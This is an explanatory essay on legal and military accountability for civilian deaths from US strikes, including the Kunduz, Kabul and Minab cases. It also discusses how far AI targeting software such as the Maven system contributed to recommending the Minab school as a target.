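Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 has set United States policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, and its current version appears to date from January 2023. It requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them.

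The directive therefore gives many people duties, and an officer who ignored those duties could face discipline or a charge of dereliction. But it creates no new crime and gives victims no right to compensation. Its scope is also disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the Pentagon's definitions at a time when people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. If officials classify a drone as less than autonomous, it may not receive the additional review.

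Reuters (2026), in *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years*, reported that a meeting in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with a pledge to hold further discussions and develop new international rules within two years. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. A diplomat from a country that favours new law called the outcome "disappointing" but said it could have been much worse.

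Other reports were gloomier. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) described the 128 countries as putting the matter off until 2028 after Russia blocked formal negotiations. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) emphasised the lack of any firm commitment. Both readings are fair, since the countries agreed to work on rules but not on whether the rules would bind them.

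The drafters could build on the 2019 wording on the chain of command and make it much more demanding. A treaty could require an army to name the officer responsible for each use of an autonomous weapon and to keep records that investigators can read. It could require states to criminalize launching such a weapon recklessly or failing to stop it when there is time. It could also require compensation regardless of fault, as Crootof proposes. A non-binding text could recommend all of this, but it could not oblige a government to prosecute its officers or pay the families of those killed.

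## Is anyone punished for civilian deaths in war today?

Courts martial sometimes imprison soldiers who murder civilians, but armies rarely punish anyone severely when a strike hits civilians by mistake. American forces killed 42 people in an Afghan hospital in 2015 and ten in Kabul in 2021, and nobody went to prison for either strike. People chose the targets in both cases, and apparently also when American missiles hit an Iranian school in 2026, so none of these cases involves an autonomous weapon. They are still the best available guide to how far a promise of accountability can be trusted, because investigators could at least question whoever approved the target.

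### From the first report to a court martial

Suppose that the relatives of nine dead villagers tell a journalist that an American drone hit their homes. In the US armed forces, the case would normally go through these steps:

| Step | What someone has to decide | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| First report | Whether to pass on a claim from troops, relatives, journalists or monitoring groups | The unit or headquarters that receives it |
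| Credibility assessment | Whether American forces more likely than not harmed civilians | The command that ran the operation |
| Administrative investigation | What went wrong, and whether anyone broke the rules | A commander, who appoints an investigating officer and can accept or reject the findings |
| Criminal investigation | Whether there is evidence of a crime | Military criminal investigators |
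| Discipline | Whether to reprimand someone or remove them from command | Commanders |
| Prosecution | Whether to hold a court martial | Independent military prosecutors for murder and manslaughter, commanders for lesser charges such as dereliction of duty |
| Payment | Whether to offer the family money, without admitting liability | Commanders |

The command that carried out the strike makes many of these decisions. It has the video, the radio logs and the witnesses, but its officers may be judging their own orders. A case can end at any step because nobody orders the next one, even if no one has concluded that punishment is undeserved.

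Congress gave the new independent prosecutors authority over murder and manslaughter committed after late December 2023. This partly answers Chomanski's complaint that commanders decide whether to prosecute their own subordinates. However, a strike reaches the prosecutors only if somebody first treats it as a possible crime.

### The hospital in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015, the crew of an American AC-130 gunship, a large, heavily armed aircraft, fired on a hospital in Kunduz for about half an hour. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that ran the hospital, had given the military its coordinates days earlier. The attack killed 42 patients, relatives and staff.

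US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, published its investigation in April 2016. The crew had taken off early for an emergency, without a full briefing or the list of places they must not attack. Some of their communications equipment then failed. They were supposed to support Afghan troops against a Taliban-held building, but after they moved away to avoid a suspected missile, the coordinates for that building pointed their sensors at an open field. They looked for a building nearby that matched the description and settled on the hospital. The American officer on the ground who authorised the attack could see neither building. The crew sent the hospital's coordinates to headquarters just before firing, but nobody there noticed that it was on the list of places they must not attack. MSF telephoned during the attack, but the firing continued for some time.

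Central Command disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures ranging from counselling and retraining to written reprimands and removal from command. Nobody faced criminal charges. The investigation found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war, but General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command, said that people typically reserve the term "war crimes" for intentional acts. That definition is narrower than the usual reading of Protocol I, which also covers reckless acts. The military offered $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each injured.

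Sixteen people were held accountable for Kunduz, a large number for such a case, but each had contributed only part of the error. The crew could blame the missing briefing, the officer on the ground could blame the crew's description, and headquarters could say it had only a minute to check the coordinates. MSF asked for an independent international inquiry, but it never took place because the United States and Afghanistan did not consent.

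### The white Toyota in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members at Kabul airport, a drone crew was watching a white Toyota Corolla. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. According to The Intercept's *The Psychological Tolls and Moral Hazards of Drone Warfare*, the people watching him mistook errands, such as loading water containers, for bombing preparations. They fired a missile as he arrived home and three children ran out to greet him. The strike killed ten people, all of them civilians and seven of them children. The military at first insisted that it had hit a terrorist, and changed its account after journalists disproved it.

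The Pentagon gave the review to Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the Air Force, who had no part in the operation. He blamed "confirmation bias", the tendency to see what one expects to see. As Talbert and Wolfendale recount in *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes*, officials had built one assumption on another over eight hours, beginning with the belief that the car was the Toyota they were looking for. Said found mistakes in carrying out the strike and failures of communication, but no violation of the law of war.

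He left discipline to the chain of command. The generals leading Central Command and Special Operations Command recommended no punishment, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted their advice in December 2021. Pentagon spokesman John Kirby described a breakdown in procedure rather than negligence or misconduct by any individual. The government promised to pay the family. Ahmadi's brother Emal had told reporters that an apology was not enough and that "whoever did this should be punished".

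An outsider investigated, but the commanders of the organisations involved advised on the consequences. The drone was remote-controlled, and its crew had watched the victim for hours. If the army couldn't find anyone to blame in that case, it would probably have even more trouble after a similar error by an autonomous weapon, because there may be nobody who looked at the car.

### How often investigations lead to punishment

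No official figure covers all strikes, but two collections of military records give some idea. In 2021 the journalist Azmat Khan published military assessments, obtained with *The New York Times*, of more than 1,300 reports of civilian deaths from the air war in Iraq and Syria. None included a finding of wrongdoing or any disciplinary action, and fewer than a dozen led to a payment. Assessments are not disciplinary files, so a few people may have received reprimands that don't appear in them. But if punishment were frequent, at least some of these records would probably mention it.

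In 2024 *The New Yorker*'s podcast *In the Dark* published a database of 781 possible war crimes by American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan since 2001, including killings, assaults and abuse of prisoners. Military investigators dismissed at least 65% of these cases. In 151 others, they found probable cause that a crime had taken place or concluded that someone had used force improperly. Those 151 cases involved 572 alleged perpetrators, of whom 130, or about 23%, were convicted. Fewer than one in five were confined, and the median sentence was eight months.

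Sentences can be much heavier when the killing is plainly deliberate, as it was at My Lai. Sergeant Robert Bales, who murdered 16 people in Afghan villages in 2012, is serving life without parole. Mistaken airstrikes often go unpunished, which supports Heller's point that many wrongful killings in human warfare already do.

### When is a mistake honest?

The military replies to its critics that honest error is not a crime. After Khan's investigation, a Central Command spokesman said that "even with the best technology in the world, mistakes do happen", and that the military tries to learn from them. The legal basis is often called the Rendulic rule. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic laid waste to northern Norway because he wrongly thought that Soviet troops were about to advance through it. After the war, an American tribunal acquitted him on that charge because the situation as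 it appeared to him could honestly have led him to think the destruction was necessary. The rule protects officers from being judged in hindsight, so that a commander does not become a criminal just because his intelligence was wrong.

Talbert and Wolfendale accept that some accidents are blameless but argue that few if any civilian deaths from American drone strikes are blameless. In their view, people deserve blame when their conduct expresses too little concern for those they harm. If someone is unaware of a danger because he didn't care enough to look for it, his ignorance does not excuse him.

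They apply this to organisations by drawing on the work of the political scientist Neta Crawford, who distinguishes genuine accidents, which nobody could reasonably have foreseen, from "systemic collateral damage", in which an army's own rules and habits make accidents recur predictably. Crawford reports that civilian deaths rose and fell when the US military changed its rules of engagement. This is good evidence that the military had more control over the number of deaths than phrases like "tragic mistake" suggest.

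An army can also keep its members ignorant. Drone pilots seldom learn why someone chose a target, and if the army investigates earlier errors badly or covers them up, pilots can't learn from those either. Each person may act on an honest and even reasonable belief, even though the organisation as a whole could have known better. Talbert and Wolfendale think that looking only at what each individual knew makes responsibility "disappear from the picture".

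They propose judging whether an army cares enough by whether it shows foreign civilians at least the concern that American planners would consider appropriate if an enemy's operations endangered American civilians. Applying this test to Kabul means asking whether Washington would have accepted confirmation bias as an enemy's explanation for killing seven American children, which it almost certainly would not have.

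This argument is stronger against the institution than against individuals. Talbert and Wolfendale concede that a commander's belief may be honest and reasonable given what reached him, so it is unclear why he should share the blame for what others kept from him. They also infer a lack of concern largely from the army's failure to fix known problems, but that failure could sometimes be due to incompetence or the difficulty of the problem. "Few if any" is a strong claim to make without examining many individual strikes. But they are right that calling a strike an "honest mistake" means only that nobody lied or meant harm, not that the army checked as carefully as it should have.

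Rather than relying mainly on punishment, they want the military and political leaders to accept blame publicly, if necessary without naming a culprit, and to apologise to the families. They reject strict criminal liability because it would convict people who were not at fault. They mention Vice Admiral William McRaven, who in 2010 went to an Afghan family to apologise for the deaths of five innocent people and offered two sheep, a local way of asking for forgiveness.

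### The plan to reduce civilian harm

The Kabul strike and Khan's reporting led Austin to order reforms. The Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, published in August 2022, provided for specialists to help commanders understand where civilians live and what they depend on. Under the plan, the armed forces were to guard against misidentification, including by countering confirmation bias, make investigations more consistent, and respond better to victims. The plan also set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to collect lessons. The Pentagon followed it with a binding instruction in December 2023.

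The plan mostly aimed to prevent and acknowledge harm, and it did not change the rules on punishment. But it could have made punishment more likely by producing better evidence. An officer who ignored a specialist's written warning would have more trouble claiming an honest mistake than one who was never warned.

In 2025, under Austin's successor Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon cut the number of staff working on civilian harm and moved to close the centre, even though Congress had established it by law. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports, citing a Bloomberg investigation, that the specialists did not assess an Iranian school before American missiles hit it. Bloomberg linked their absence to the staff cuts and to decisions that had changed the team's role. Their job was to look for such places, though it is impossible to know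 whether they would have noticed the school.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Iranian state media put the figure at 182. The Associated Press report *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) found there was still no complete list of the victims.

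The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) describes satellite images showing that the site was part of the base until it was walled off between 2013 and 2016. The school had its own website. In March, Turse reported in *Pentagon Report* (2026) that a preliminary military inquiry attributed the strike to an American "targeting error", and other reports attributed it to outdated intelligence. Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that relying on information that old showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

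Later reports made the error look less innocent. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays the *Los Angeles Times*' account that an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but nobody read the note and the databases were not connected. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* reports that senior commanders, in their hurry to supply targets for the start of the war, bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. If that is true, somebody may have been reckless rather than honestly mistaken. However, Cohen's sources are anonymous, and a general warning about many old records is weaker evidence of recklessness than a warning about this building would be.

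The inquiry has followed an unusual course. After a strike, analysts normally assess the damage in up to three phases, the last of which draws on all available intelligence. Cohen reports that the first two phases pointed to American responsibility within a week, but that nobody had ordered the third by early July. Meanwhile, a general from outside Central Command investigated and submitted his report in April, but Central Command held on to it. An official said that the failures went back years and needed more examination, and that the independent investigation had replaced the third phase. One of Cohen's sources said that "the Pentagon was in damage control".

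Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). President Trump said that month that he did not think there could be a conclusive report. In October, Common Dreams, in *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026), and other outlets reported that officials intended to withhold the report until after the midterm elections. By 23 October the Pentagon had not published the report or announced a release date or any punishment.

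The UN mission was the first to publish its conclusions, saying on 17 September that there were reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes on the school and on a sports centre in Lamerd were American war crimes. At least 178 civilians died in the two attacks, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The mission rejected the explanation that a missile meant for the base had gone astray, Anzalone writes in *UN Report* (2026). But American forces could have aimed at the building without knowing that it was a school, and Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) describes a finding that they "acted recklessly". Recklessness would generally not be enough for a conviction at the International Criminal Court, which neither the United States nor Iran has joined, and the mission itself cannot put anyone on trial.

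### Did AI choose the school?

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets in Iran and help choose weapons for them. Maven is Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources. The system included Anthropic's language model Claude. According to The Decoder, it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

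Because Maven only recommends targets, it is not an autonomous weapon, and there should be a record of who approved the school.

Accounts differ on how much the software contributed. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people working with old information. Bloomberg's sources, as EconoTimes relays them, said that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility, that Maven then recommended it for attack, and that some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame, and that Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. These accounts are compatible, since a human error in a database could have become a recommendation that people then approved without looking at a recent photograph.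 The Pentagon has not published its findings, so the AI's role is not yet established. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that a human had made the final decision, but this was his own assessment.

Software that prepares a target list in minutes instead of hours also makes it tempting to check the list just as quickly. Careful checking was still possible, since 125 people spending an hour on each target could have checked 1,000 targets in one eight-hour day. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). That could catch an outdated label, but if staff trusted the first recommendation too readily, they may do the same with the second check.

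Deaths in later strikes may not even be reported. *Pentagon Has Not Disclosed Most US Strikes on Iran* (DeCamp, 2026) cites a November NBC News report that the United States and Iran were still attacking each other almost daily and that the Pentagon had not disclosed most of its recent strikes. A family that cannot find out whose missile hit its home does not know which government to ask for an investigation.
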